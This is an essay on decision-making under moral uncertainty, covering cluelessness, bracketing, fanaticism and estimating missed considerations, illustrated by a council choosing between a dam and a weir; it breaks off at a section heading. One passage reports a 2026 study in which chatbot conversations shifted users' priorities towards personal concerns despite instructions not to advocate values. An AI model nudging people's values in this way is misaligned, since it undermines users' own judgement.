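If the council builds the dam, the families who leave the valley will meet different people and have different children than if they had stayed. One of their descendants may start a war or cure a disease. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used such effects to attack consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. He argued that the effects of an act often do not die away like ripples in a pond, as some consequentialists had assumed, because small changes now alter who will exist later. The unforeseeable effects of an ordinary act may then be far larger than the foreseeable ones, and someone who has to count them all has no idea what to do. Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for this inability to tell which option has the better overall consequences.

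The obvious reply is that effects nobody can foresee are as likely to favour one option as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of picking up a pen. Suppose that, through a long chain of tiny disturbances, using one hand will cause more typhoons over the next thousand years than using the other, and that nobody has any evidence about which hand it is. If the probability of the extra typhoons is the same either way, the expected difference between the hands is

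[P(typhoons | left) − P(typhoons | right)] × harm = 0 × harm = 0

and this is true however terrible the typhoons would be.

This reply needs a principle of indifference, under which people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. Such principles have a bad reputation because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a hidden stone can give red a probability of a half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or a third by dividing them into red, blue and green. Lenman doubted that anyone could find a version strong enough to rescue the consequentialist.

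Hilary Greaves defended a limited use of indifference in 2016. She thinks equal probabilities are justified in cases of what she calls simple cluelessness, where the evidence is symmetrical. For example, any reason to fear that using the left hand will cause a typhoon is equally a reason to fear that using the right hand will. The council could reason this way about whether to start work on a Monday or a Tuesday.

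In cases of complex cluelessness, by contrast, there is different evidence on each side and no clear way to weigh it. Irrigation from the dam might keep the town prosperous for generations, but it might also draw thousands of people to live below a wall that later councils neglect. The council can find examples of towns with each outcome, but the evidence on the two sides isn't symmetrical. The indifference principle therefore doesn't apply, and the council can't justify setting the difference at zero.

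When the stakes are large, a small error in a probability can erase an option's lead. Suppose that 10,000 points of welfare depend on whether the town below the dam eventually floods. Both of the council's theories count welfare, and its combined credence in them is 0.9. Nobody can forecast a flood over the next two centuries to within one-thirtieth of a percentage point, yet an error of that size would change the dam's total by 0.9 × 10,000 × 0.00033, or about 3 points. That is the dam's whole lead over the weir on the two theories.

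Greaves may be right about simple cluelessness, but the encyclopedia notes that evidence may not usually be truly symmetrical. The council probably has some evidence about the families' descendants, since moving to town will change their schooling and split up relatives. The claim that the long-run effects cancel out is a claim about evidence, so the council can check it. For each reason to expect the dam to turn out better in the long run, it should be able to name a matching reason for the weir. If it can't, its claim amounts to saying that it has no usable estimate.

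### Effects that nobody can estimate

Jackson's doctor knew the odds for each drug, but an agent facing complex cluelessness doesn't know the odds for each option. Philosophers often represent this uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. They call one option better than another only if its expected value is higher under some functions in the set and lower under none.

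*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can give to a charity that prevents malaria or to one that grants wishes to sick children. The malaria charity is worth 10 to the child it saves, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations get −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they do not. If the donor pays for the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. If she gives to the malaria charity, the population may grow, and the probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

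The wish has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The expected value of the malaria donation ranges from 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60 to 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15. Neither option is better across the whole range, although saving a life is plainly better for the two children together.

Philosophers disagree about what the donor should do. On permissive views she may choose either option, since each is better somewhere in the range. Mogensen worries that if most choices have this structure, almost everything becomes permissible. Greaves tentatively says that it is indeterminate what the donor ought to do. Views that favour caution when the odds are unclear do give an answer. For instance, a donor who judged each option by its worst expected value would pay for the wish, because 6 is better than −60. But the speculative effects would then decide her choice, and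 a child would die of malaria as a result.

Mogensen and David Thorstad have considered heuristics, rules of thumb that an agent can follow without estimating everything. In 2022 they examined robust satisficing as a norm for long-term policy. Under this norm, an agent looks for an option that does well enough in as many plausible futures as possible, rather than the one with the highest expected value. Suppose a town council must choose between a weir that would work tolerably in either a dry century or a wet one, and a dam that would be excellent in one and ruinous in the other. A council following this norm would build the weir without having to decide how likely each century is.

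But the council may be just as clueless about which heuristic to trust for the distant future as it was about the dam. It does somewhat better if it asks which rule would be best to follow in many decisions, or for all councils to follow, because the long-run effects of a general practice are sometimes easier to predict than those of a single act. A rule against building anything that later generations can't afford to maintain might be defensible for this reason. It is hard to say how often this works, and even a good rule gives the council a reason to follow it but no reason to think that the effects the council ignored were small.

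### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues propose that an agent should set aside, or "bracket", the beneficiaries about whom she is clueless and decide based on the rest. The donor would bracket future generations and give to the malaria charity, because 10 for one child is more than 1 for the other. They offer this as a different account of what to choose when nobody can say which option has the best total consequences, not as a shortcut to finding that option.

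In bottom-up bracketing, one of two versions, the agent goes through the beneficiaries one at a time and drops anyone for whom she can't compare the options. This can go badly wrong, as one of their examples, adapted to the river, shows. The council has no idea whether the coming century will be dry or wet.

| | Farmer | East village | West village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam, dry century | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
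| Dam, wet century | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Weir, dry century | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Weir, wet century | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Depending on the weather, either option might be better for East village, and the same is true for West village. The council therefore sets both villages aside and considers only the farmer, who does better with the dam. Yet whatever the weather, the weir produces 20 points and the dam only 11.

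In top-down bracketing, which Kollin and colleagues prefer, the agent looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries whose combined outcomes she can compare. Here the largest such group is everyone, so the council builds the weir. Top-down bracketing agrees with ordinary consequentialism whenever the overall comparison is clear. The example also shows that setting aside unclear considerations one by one can discard two that would have been decisive together.

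Sometimes the largest comparable groups favor different options. Suppose the dam would help the upper farms by 1 point if the century is dry, the weir would help the lower farms by 1 point if it is wet, and neither would make a difference otherwise. The dam is then better for the upper farms and the weir for the lower ones. Which option is better for all the farms together depends on the weather, and the council has no probabilities for the weather. Neither group can be enlarged without losing the comparison, so top-down bracketing gives no ranking.

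Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. The council might prefer the dam to the weir because of the farmers, the weir to waiting because of the flooded households, and waiting to the dam because of the fishermen, if in each comparison it was clueless about the effects on everyone else. Kollin and colleagues accept this. They suggest a rule on which an option is impermissible only if some rival beats both that option and everything that option beats. In a simple circle of three, no option has such a rival, so all three are permissible. They also extend bracketing to sequences of choices in a way meant to stop an agent from trading around the circle and losing value for nothing.

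Brian Hedden raises a deeper objection to principles of this kind. He argues that if the council can't compare the dam and the weir for future residents, the reasons on their behalf are not evenly balanced, so a small benefit to a farmer need not decide the matter. Kollin and colleagues answer that this begs the question, since they propose that such residents supply no reason either way. That reply seems fair, but it leaves the proposal supported mainly by the intuition that the donor should save the child.

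The result also depends on who or what counts as a beneficiary. The dam will change who is born. If a person who never exists counts as having a welfare of zero, every possible child with a good life does better under whichever option leads to her birth. Each option would then be better for a large group of possible children, and bracketing would often give no guidance. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better than persons as the units. A council that did this would have to explain why it was dividing its duties by place and date when it cares about people.

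If the units can be settled and the largest comparable group consists of people living in the next few decades, bracketing would let the council set aside the dam's effects on the distant future within the welfare row. The dam would then keep its 3-point lead. Kollin and colleagues similarly think that, in charity, bracketing favours helping people now over trying to shape the far future. Bracketing would not let the council drop the old promise to the families, which is on record.

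The proposal is new and still debated. In August 2026, an essay competition on cluelessness at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, drew 76 entries. Aldred and Tremlett report in *Results* (2026) that a defence of bottom-up bracketing shared second place, and that the judges, who included Mogensen and two of the four inventors of bracketing, did not award a further prize of up to $50,000.

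### Considerations with a tiny probability

The council kept a tenth of its credence for "something else". Suppose that, out of this tenth, it assigns 0.001 of its total credence to a theory on which the dam is 10,000 points worse than the weir. This subtracts 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points from the dam's lead of 3, leaving it 7 points behind, so the council would build the weir because of a theory it is 99.9 per cent sure is false.

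A smaller credence would not have solved the problem. If the council gives a theory a credence of c, the theory reverses the result whenever it scores the dam more than 3/c points below the weir. That threshold is 3,000 points at a credence of one in a thousand and 3 million at one in a million. Letting a tiny probability of an enormous stake decide the choice is called fanaticism. A rule is fanatical if, for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is a finite good so large that the rule ranks that probability of getting it above the sure good. A matching condition applies to bad outcomes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical whenever the stakes have no upper limit.

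The council could reject the theory by claiming to know that it is false. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, thinks this reply works better against outlandish claims about the facts than against moral theories. A stranger who promises miracles in exchange for a wallet is almost certainly lying. But multiplying all the eviction theory's scores by 333 produces a theory that puts the dam about 10,000 points below the weir instead of 30. The two theories agree about which option is better in every case and give the same explanation, so ordinary moral argument can hardly show that one is true and the other false. Baker adds that few people can claim to know that Kant was wrong to think some acts absolutely forbidden.

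MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that fanaticism is also a problem for decisions under factual uncertainty, and that any solution there will probably also work for moral uncertainty. Baker doubts this. The council's figures show what each remedy would do.

**Discounting small probabilities.** The council could ignore any theory with a credence below, say, 0.01. It would then choose the dam again, and the scores on the other theories would not change. But the threshold is arbitrary, and an agent who treats tiny probabilities as zero must value a lottery with a near-certain penny and a tiny chance of doom the same as a sure penny. Small risks also add up. A council that ignored an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster in each of 1,000 decisions would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. This objection has less force against ignoring a single moral theory, since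 the theory is either true in all 1,000 decisions or in none of them. It still applies if the council ignores fifty different theories with a credence of 0.001 each, because their combined credence is 5 per cent.

Discounting also depends on how the council divides up the theories. The magnified eviction theory has a credence of 0.001 if the council treats it as a separate theory. The council could instead treat it as a version of the view that eviction is wrong in itself. That view would then have a credence of 0.301, far above any reasonable threshold, and its average objection to the dam would rise from 30 points to about 63.

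**Bounded scales.** Baker's most promising candidate converts choiceworthiness into a utility that cannot pass a fixed limit, which is one way to represent an aversion to risk. One suitable formula is U(x) = B × tanh(x/B), where x is choiceworthiness and B is the limit. Tanh is a curve that is nearly straight around zero and flattens towards 1 and −1. The table applies the formula to the council's figures, assuming the extreme theory scores the weir at 0 and the dam at −10,000.

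| Limit (B) | Dam's lead on the two named theories | Dam's lead with the extreme theory added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | −4.6 |
| None | 3.0 | −7.0 |

With a limit of 1,000, the dam wins, as intended. With a limit of 10,000, the extreme theory still decides the outcome. With a limit of 100, which Baker uses for illustration, the dam loses even without the extreme theory, because the curve narrows the gap between the welfare theory's 100 and 80. The choice of limit would need a justification, which the council doesn't have.

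Baker also objects that huge differences in stakes disappear near the limit. Suppose one theory with a credence of 0.49 assigns 100,000 points to one option, and another with a credence of 0.51 assigns 10,000 points to its rival. A limit of 100 reduces both amounts to 100, so the agent follows the second theory because of its slightly higher credence, even though it has a tenth as much at stake. Baker's other objection is that an agent who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether risk aversion is appropriate here, and if it isn't, far more is at stake in the choice. The council can't solve the problem by insisting that every moral theory has a bounded scale of its own, because on some theories each extra person helped matters as much as the last, and the council can't rule out all of these theories.

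The council could normalise the scores by stretching or shrinking each theory's scores until they all have the same spread, which gives equally credible theories equal influence. If the extreme theory scores waiting the same as the weir, it then reduces the dam's lead of 0.013 standard deviations by only 0.002, and the dam wins narrowly. But the reduction would be the same if the theory scored the dam ten million points worse instead of 10,000. In Baker's example, someone divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion based on a film, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Normalisation would give her as strong a reason to go bowling as to support famine relief.

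**Trimmed means and medians.** Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, assume that the theories already share a scale and so cannot be normalised further. They instead change how the theories' values are averaged. In their example, a firefighting robot must choose between two rooms. A theory with a credence of 0.99 slightly favours the left room, valuing it at −1 and the right at −2. A theory with a credence of 0.01 strongly favours the right room, valuing it at −1,000 and the left at −10,000. The robot goes right if it maximises expected choiceworthiness, which is −11.98 for the right room and −100.99 for the left.

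Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, someone could add theories with a combined credence of at most k that would dictate the ranking of the options. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero. A trimmed mean drops the theories with the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a set share of credence at each end, so added theories with no more than that share cannot dictate the ranking. Ranking options by their median score prevents any added theories with less than half the credence from dictating the ranking.

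Trimming a tenth from each end would remove the extreme theory and return the dam's lead to 3. It would also remove the eviction theory if the council's credence in it fell to 0.05, yet the council should not ignore a one-in-twenty chance of gravely wronging the families. The median is worse, because the welfare theory has more than half the credence and each option's median is therefore its welfare score. The dam wins by 100 to 80, and would still do so if the wrong of eviction were multiplied by a million. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this loss of sensitivity to the stakes and favour a moderate amount of trimming.

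### Accepting fanaticism

Since all these remedies have drawbacks, some philosophers have asked whether fanaticism is so bad. One argument for fanaticism starts with a choice that doesn't look fanatical. A thousand villagers have the same illness. The council can cure one of them, chosen by lottery, or try a treatment that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of curing them all and would cure them slightly more completely. Each villager has the same chance of a cure either way, but the treatment would give a better cure. If an option that is better for each person is better overall, the council should try the treatment. By the same reasoning, a council with a billion patients should give up curing one person for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of curing everyone.

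This argument is hard to resist, but it doesn't establish full fanaticism. Someone who cares about average welfare, and thinks there is a limit to how well any one life can go, can accept the treatment without letting tiny probabilities determine every choice. The argument is also about the number of people helped, so it doesn't show that a moral theory with a credence of 0.001 should determine what the council builds.

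There are formal arguments against fanaticism. Given weak assumptions, a fanatical agent must prefer some gambles to every one of their possible outcomes. Such an agent will sometimes give something up to avoid learning how a gamble turned out, or make a series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off than another series she could have chosen.

According to Baker, an agent who accepted fanaticism would have to make research into theories with very high stakes a top priority. Because some theories make the stakes infinite, this research would soon take her beyond philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. If she gave some credence to infinite stakes on both sides of a choice, the expected value of her options could be undefined, and she could not use the rule to choose between them. Baker treats these consequences as a reason to prefer other approaches to moral uncertainty,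 such as following the theory one finds most credible, though those approaches also have problems.

For a council, discounting seems the least bad remedy. Bounded scales, normalisation and medians all deal with a theory the council barely believes by changing how it treats the welfare and eviction theories, to which it gives substantial credence. Discounting does not change how it treats those two theories. But whoever sets the threshold and groups the theories can choose the result, so the council should do both before it works out the totals.

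### What to record

When the council removes a row, it should record what the row was, in words the people affected would recognise, and its reason for removing it. It should also record the switching value, which is how large the item would have to be to change which option comes out best.

| Row set aside | Reason | Evidence to record | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance effects of starting on Monday or Tuesday | They cancel | Each reason for expecting harm from one day applies equally to the other | Any evidence that favours one day, if nothing else separates them |
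| Growth of the town below the dam over two centuries | No usable estimate | The range of forecasts, with some favouring each option, and the group whose outcomes the council could compare | A welfare loss from the dam of more than 3⅓ points relative to the weir |
| Theory on which the dam is 10,000 points worse | Credence of 0.001 | The threshold, the date the council set it, and how it grouped the theories | A stake above 3,000 points at this credence |

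The last entry is the difficult one, because 10,000 is already more than 3,000. By removing this row, the council changed the result from a 7-point win for the weir to a 3-point win for the dam. If the council records only "too unlikely to consider" as its reason, the families who lose their homes will have no way of knowing that the exclusion changed the result.

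## Estimating how much the list has missed

The council can record why it removed a row only if somebody proposed that row. It can at most estimate how likely it is that there are considerations nobody has thought of, and how much they might matter. The councillors' feeling that the list is complete is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

### What people leave off their own lists

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list their objectives, the things they want a decision to achieve. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme or a summer internship. The students then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and marked which they had already written down in some form. An objective that a student ticked but had not written down counted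 as missed.

| Decision | Students | Average ticked | Already written down | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time MBA | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Executive MBA | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

The students who were choosing an internship at the time had a week to think, with a reminder partway through, but they did hardly any better than the others.

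The internship students rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as the ones they had written down, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. The executive students ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones had been their own. Thirty-five per cent had missed the objective they ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five.

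A list of sensible-sounding aims may tempt people to tick too many. Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous and that people ticking for show would be unlikely to rate those items as important. They also included a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, which the internship students rated at only 2.9. But they added it at the rating stage, so it doesn't show how many spurious items the students would have ticked. The students were generous in matching their own objectives to the master list, which makes their lists look more complete than they were. One student, for example, counted having a multicultural group of coworkers as a match for the chance to meet senior managers.

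The same pattern appeared in a real company. Keeney interviewed twelve executives of Seagate Software, a new firm formed from about a dozen acquisitions, for around an hour each and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14 (36 per cent). Although Keeney asked about the firm's objectives for society, only one executive mentioned being a good corporate citizen. This is a single case, but it suggests people may be worse at remembering other people's interests than their own.

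Bond and colleagues did not test whether the missing objectives led to worse decisions. A student who forgot half her reasons for choosing a school may still have chosen the right one.

### Which prompts help

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 students to list their objectives for an internship, then gave them a second chance. The first lists averaged 6.4 objectives. One group was simply asked to review the list. The others also read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt.

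| Second request | Average number added | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any others under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Four out of five students who only reviewed their list added nothing, so a council learns very little when it asks "Have we forgotten anything?" and no one answers. Students given higher targets added more objectives, and on average they rated the additions about as highly as their original entries (7.23 against 7.28). The headings added little to the effect of the warning.

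In another of the experiments, students choosing an MBA programme missed more objectives when they saw examples first. Those who saw four sample objectives before they started missed 10.8 on average, while those who received no help missed 7.9. Research on memory has found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Councillors should therefore write their own lists before anyone shows them Ross's duties or Nussbaum's capabilities. Bond and colleagues recommend that each member of a group also try to double that first list before the group discusses anything, since discussion draws people towards the ideas they have just heard.

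### Lists from language models

A council might also ask a language model for suggestions. *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Simon and Siebert, compared a model's objectives with those that decision analysts had published for six organisational or policy decisions. Simon and Siebert scored each set from 1 to 7 on nine qualities and asked analysts from the original studies to check the scores. The median score for completeness was 2.75. For the evacuation of large buildings, the model left out the risks to rescuers and the effect on victims' friends and relatives. It did best on military energy policy, where the experts had taken their objectives from public documents that may have been in the model's training data.

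The model also produced too many items, often about 20, and many overlapped. Explaining what a good list requires barely helped. Keeney still judged the evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create", though not fit for a serious analysis. All the scored lists came from GPT-4o Mini, a small model, and newer models are far better. Simon and Siebert report the same general weaknesses in the other models they tried, but those are now old too, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model would miss.

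Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič likewise found ChatGPT and DeepSeek useful for collecting and structuring criteria but not yet able to support the whole decision process (*Utilizing Large Language Models for Supporting Multi-Criteria Decision Modelling Method DEX*). Simon and Siebert advise decision-makers to list their own objectives before the model proposes any, according to *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, a summary from Siebert's institution, MCI. The 2010 experiments support that order.

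Talking to a model may also change how much weight people give to what is already on the list. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes about a dilemma between personal advancement and commitments to someone close to them. The models had instructions not to advocate any value or recommend an action, but the conversations still temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. The control group read a fixed set of considerations written by the same models, so the conversation itself seems to have made a difference. A council deciding whether to evict people for the town's benefit has reason to be wary of a shift in that direction, although its decision is rather different from a choice about one's own career.

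### Why a gap is hard to see

People could compensate for a short list by assigning a lot of credence to the catch-all, the entry for "something not on this list". *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether they do. A fault tree sorts the things that could go wrong into branches, and this one covered the reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". They estimated the share of failures under each and put 7.8 per cent under the last.

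Another group saw the tree without the starting, ignition and vandalism branches. The first group had attributed 39 per cent of failures to those three, so the catch-all should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose only to 14.0 per cent. When the tree instead lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, the catch-all should have reached 61.1 per cent but reached only 22.7 per cent. Experienced mechanics did better, but made only about half the necessary adjustment. *Fault Trees* also reported that people thought a branch more important when they saw it split into two.

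Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The first explanation had the broadest support, though confusion about the branches contributed in some cases. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), suggest another mechanism, in which people start by giving every entry an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. Knowledge helps under either explanation, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that even people who knew more about the subject did not adjust fully.

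The cause matters for the council's credence of 0.1 in "something else". If Fox and Clemen are right, that figure may depend partly on how many theories the council has named. An equal split would give "something else" a third of the credence beside two named theories and a tenth beside nine, but naming more theories should lower it only by the credence those theories deserve. The council could test for this effect by removing the eviction theory, which has a credence of 0.3, and showing the shortened table to people who have not seen the full one. If they broadly share the council's views, their credence in "something else" should be about 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If it is much lower, the council has reason to doubt its own figure too.

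### From personal aims and cars to moral considerations

These experiments concern students' aims and faults in cars, and their percentages should not be applied to ethics. A student is the authority on what she wants from an internship, so her tick more or less settles whether an objective belongs on her list. A councillor, however, may be wrong about whether "the beauty of the river" matters morally, whether or not they tick it. Nobody can calculate what share of moral considerations a list has missed without already knowing what those considerations are.

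The gap could be larger in ethics. A master list contains only what somebody has thought of, so an objective that everyone overlooked would not count as missing. Moral considerations also often concern people who are absent when the list is made. But the gap could also be smaller, because people have argued about ethics in public for centuries and the council can use the results, whereas nobody publishes a list of a particular student's aims.

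The failure to notice omissions probably does carry over to moral considerations. The students knew what they wanted, and most drivers have heard of ignition trouble, yet an incomplete list looked complete to them. There is no obvious reason why people would be better at noticing what is missing when the subject is moral. The experiments do not measure deeper unawareness, such as the council's ignorance of the old promise or a society's unawareness of a wrong it has no word for.

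### The argument from history

Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that our society is unknowingly guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing. The first is inductive. Most other societies, past and present, have been guilty of such wrongdoing without knowing it, so ours probably is too. People who kept slaves or persecuted heretics often thought they were living decent lives.

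Societies learn, which is a fair reason to lower the estimate. A country that has abolished slavery and given women the vote has corrected some of its worst mistakes, and this should make it less likely than its predecessors to be committing another. But earlier societies had also given up barbarities, and Williams's conclusion requires only one remaining mistake, so it could be true even of a society much better than its ancestors.

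The argument uses our present moral views to identify the mistakes of past societies, so a critic might also say that it undermines itself, because if those views are unreliable, so is the historical record based on them. This would be a serious problem if every judgement about the past were equally doubtful. But the induction needs only the cases we can judge with confidence, and we can be far more confident that slavery was wrong than that we have made no comparable mistake.

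People committed many past wrongs despite knowing the objections to them. Aristotle reported that some of his contemporaries thought slavery contrary to nature, and enslaved people knew the objection themselves, but those with power dismissed it. The historical record is therefore evidence about considerations that people score too low, or refuse to score at all, as well as about ones they never thought of. The council should pay particular attention to complaints it has already heard and set aside.

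Williams's other argument is disjunctive, meaning that it relies on the chance that at least one of several things is true. A society can go wrong about which beings matter, what is good for them, what it owes them and much else. Each particular mistake may seem unlikely, but avoiding catastrophe requires avoiding all of them. Suppose there are ten possible wrongs, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being real. The chance of at least one is

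1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40

With twenty such wrongs it is 64 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the possibilities are independent. If all ten were either true together or false together, the chance of at least one being true would be only 5 per cent. This might be roughly the case for several wrongs that all depended on whether animals have moral standing. If no two could be true at once, the chances would add up to 50 per cent. Some pairs do exclude each other, since, given the same facts, a society cannot be gravely wrong both for permitting a practice and for not permitting it. Real possibilities are a mixture, so the same ten credences are consistent with any chance between 5 and 50 per cent.

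The individual credences are also suspect. If people think a branch is more important when it is split into pieces, they will probably assign too much total credence when they list twenty separate ways we might be doing something terrible, and too little when they ask only "Are we doing anything terrible?"

Even if we accept the disjunctive argument, it covers only wrongs that somebody can already name. Any of these that bears on the decision should have its own row in the ledger, and the catch-all is for the rest. But the rest also consists of many possibilities, and someone who finds each of them far-fetched may still underrate the chance that at least one is real.

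### Considerations that reverse the answer

How much a gap in the list matters depends on what is missing. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described crucial considerations, which would overturn an agent's conclusion and call for a major change of direction if the agent took them into account. In one example, a citizen is deciding whether to vote. At first it seems she should, because voting helps the better candidate. However, her vote is very unlikely to decide the election, so she should do something more useful. But the result will affect millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it is worth a trip to the polling station. Yet if the election is close enough for one vote to matter, about half the voters are backing the worse candidate, so either the candidates differ little or voters are bad at telling which is better.

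Each added consideration reverses the previous conclusion, so adding more doesn't bring an agent steadily closer to the right answer. The agent therefore can't infer how reliable a list is from how complete it is, and a list that is nine-tenths complete may even lead to worse decisions than a shorter one.

The dam leads the weir by only 3 points on the two named theories, so an ordinary omission could reverse the council's decision. If both theories counted the missing row, the decision would reverse if the dam scored more than 3⅓ points below the weir on that row, the same threshold as for a duplicate row. If only the eviction theory counted it, as might be true of the old promise, the difference would have to exceed 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 points. A missing row is much less likely to change a council's decision to repair the town's only bridge when every reason it can think of favours the repair.

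### Whether anyone could know that the list was complete

Laskowski (2017) argues in *Epistemic modesty in ethics* that we will never fully know the true ethical theory, because the world will always have morally significant features we are unaware of. He reaches this conclusion by testing a simple theory, that people should always do whatever produces the most pleasure at the time, against a series of cases.

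In the first case, someone can spend the afternoon gardening, which is worth 12 units of pleasure, or going to the dump, which is worth 8. The theory recommends gardening. But she must first fetch tools to garden, which is worth −1, or load the truck to go to the dump, which is worth +1. The theory therefore recommends loading the truck and then gardening, which she cannot do without the tools. It should have compared whole sequences of actions. Fetching the tools and gardening is worth 11 in total, while loading the truck and going to the dump is worth 9.

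The revised theory is incomplete in the case of Alf, whose former fiancée has invited him to her wedding. It would be best if he went and behaved himself, but he would misbehave if he went. The theory needs a rule for whether Alf should choose by what he could do or by what he would do. If the rule is to choose by what he would do, a third case reveals another gap. Two people each have buttons A and B. It is best if both press B, second best if both press A, and disastrous if they press different buttons. If both press A, neither could have done better alone, so neither has acted wrongly under the theory, although together they should have pressed B.

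None of the earlier versions accounted for the feature that the next case revealed. Laskowski thinks the history of ethics has followed much the same pattern, and he takes this as strong inductive evidence that the process will not end. He isn't a sceptic about ethics in general, since he thinks we can know that some theories are false, and know a good deal about the true one, even if we can never state it completely.

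Even if all this is right, the undiscovered features may not matter much, because each correction could be smaller than the last. Laskowski's own examples don't seem to fit that pattern, since what people owe as a group seems at least as important as the order in which someone does her chores. But three cases can't establish a trend, and the council needs a tolerable list for one valley rather than a complete theory. The thesis gives the council good reason not to be certain that its list is complete, but no estimate of how likely it is that a missing feature matters here.

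### What a realistic credence might rest on

"Something important is missing" could mean that the ledger lacks a row the councillors would accept as important once they saw it, or that it lacks one that would change their decision. The council needs a separate estimate for each.

A credence well above a half in the first kind of gap seems reasonable for one person's first draft, because in both MBA studies more than 70 per cent of the students missed at least one of their own top five objectives. Pooling independent lists should lower that credence, and the overlap between the lists can suggest by how much. Ecologists use Anne Chao's formula to estimate how many species a survey has missed. They square the number of species found in only one sample and divide by twice the number found in exactly two. In the Seagate interviews, 3 objectives came from only one executive each and 7 from exactly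 two, which gives 3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 0.6 of an objective still missing. Although all but one of the executives had missed most of the list, the twelve together had probably found nearly everything that people like them would think of.

If twelve residents of the town and valley wrote separate lists and the same calculation gave 8, the council would know to keep asking. A low result would be less informative, because the formula generally gives a minimum and can't account for considerations that nobody in the group could have raised. Twelve councillors with similar backgrounds could write almost identical lists and all miss the same consideration.

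Past decisions offer a partial check on shared blind spots. The council could take twenty older dams whose planners published their reasons beforehand, and count how many had officials who later admitted ignoring something serious. If there were eight, 40 per cent would be a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the council's own list has missed something serious. Such admissions can take decades, so recent projects will look better than they should, while badly planned dams may attract more study than good ones. Williams's induction is a reason to raise the figure somewhat, because officials can't admit to a wrong that their whole society still fails to recognise.

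The credence that an omission would change the decision should usually be lower. Suppose each missing row is as likely to favour the dam as the weir, and its effect on the gap between them is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. One such row would have a 27 per cent chance of overturning the dam's 3-point lead, four independent rows a 38 per cent chance, and nine a 42 per cent chance. The chance would stay below 50 per cent however many rows were missing.

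That ceiling no longer holds if the omissions tend to favour one option. If each of the four rows favoured the weir by 2 points on average, the chance of a reversal would be 69 per cent. The council has some reason to expect this, because the old promise, the grief of leaving home and the loss of a community all count against the dam, and the people most likely to raise them live in the valley. The council should find out whose lists it has not yet seen before it settles on a figure for the catch-all.

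## Weighing the considerations on the list

The council still has to turn its scores into a decision, and its two theories support different options. The dam is best if only welfare counts, but the weir is best if eviction is also wrong in itself. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing when theories conflict. On the council's figures, some of these rules favour the dam, some favour the weir and some leave the two tied. The council also gives a tenth of its credence to "something else", but none of the rules can use it because that entry has no scores.

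### Following the most credible theory

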